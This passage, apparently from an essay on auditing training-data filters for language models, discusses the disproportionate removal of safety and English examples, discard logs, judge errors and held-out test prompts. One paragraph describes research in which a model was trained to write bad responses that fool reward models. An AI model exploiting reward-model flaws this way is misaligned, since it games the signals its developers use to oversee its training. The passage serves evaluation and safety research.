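| WildChat (real conversations) | 18.7% |
| Aya (multilingual) | 11.7% |
| NuminaMath (mathematics) | 7.9% |

The safety filter removed examples from the two safety collections at about twice the overall rate. One removed example was a one-sentence refusal of a request about illegal pornography, while a retained refusal also suggested a legal alternative. Removing curt refusals might be sensible, and the models still improved on the attack test, but a developer would want to know about these removals before using the filter on another training set.

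Unexpectedly, the filter also removed English conversations more often than non-English ones, by a factor of 1.46 in the WildChat part and 1.73 in Aya. However, the paper defines these ratios inconsistently. If 1.46 compares English with the WildChat average instead, English conversations would have been at least 2.2 times as likely to be removed as those in the other major languages, which the filter removed at no more than 0.65 times that average.

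Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3's unusually clean data may explain this, since earlier work found that non-English training data can weaken safety. They didn't compare the finished models across languages, so the effect on users is unknown. The skew was unintended, and an overall safety score couldn't have revealed it.

The researchers published their removal data along with a tool that lets others change the share removed or filter only certain parts of Tulu 3. This is a good model for a public discard log. A developer could use the tool to exempt the safety collections from filtering, or to cap removals in each part at 20%, and then measure how much of the safety gain remains.

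### Objections to keeping the prompts

None of these methods requires reading every discarded prompt, which would be impractical for a large dataset. In the training runs by Xu and colleagues, between 6.6% and 18.3% of comparisons went to the stronger judge. Their judge handled 200 requests a minute in the benchmark tests, and at that rate the largest training run would need less than two hours of judging. Expert time is harder to reduce, which is a reason to have experts review a sample from the log.

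A stronger judge may also make the same mistakes as the reward model, so the objection is serious here. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 21% of the hardest RM-Bench comparisons and barely outperformed the small reward model on safety. Using several reward models doesn't solve the problem, since earlier work cited by Hahami and colleagues found that they can fail in the same ways.

Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to write bad responses that leading reward models would score highly, and it succeeded over 80% of the time. Some of the responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. But the method relies on two reward models disagreeing, so it would miss errors they share. The best available remedy is to have people check a random sample of cases where the judge and the reward model agree. If reviewers found no errors in 300 such cases, the error rate would probably be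 below 1%, assuming that the reviewers would recognize an error.

Finally, a developer who finds failures in the discard set will want to train on those prompts, but a prompt used for training is no longer a fair test. The developer should therefore set aside part of the discard set before anyone examines it and use only the rest for training. Many prompts are near copies, so the split should keep similar prompts together. RIP's discard set, for example, included 646 requests built from the same template, and a purely random split would put almost identical prompts on both sides.

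Overlap can also arise without repairs. WildBench's 1,024 test prompts come from WildChat, the source of RIP's training prompts, so anyone using both sets needs to check for duplicates. A developer who repeatedly chose filters by their results on the reserved prompts would also gradually turn those prompts into training data. The developer can delay this by using only part of the reserve for each new model and adding newly discarded prompts to it.
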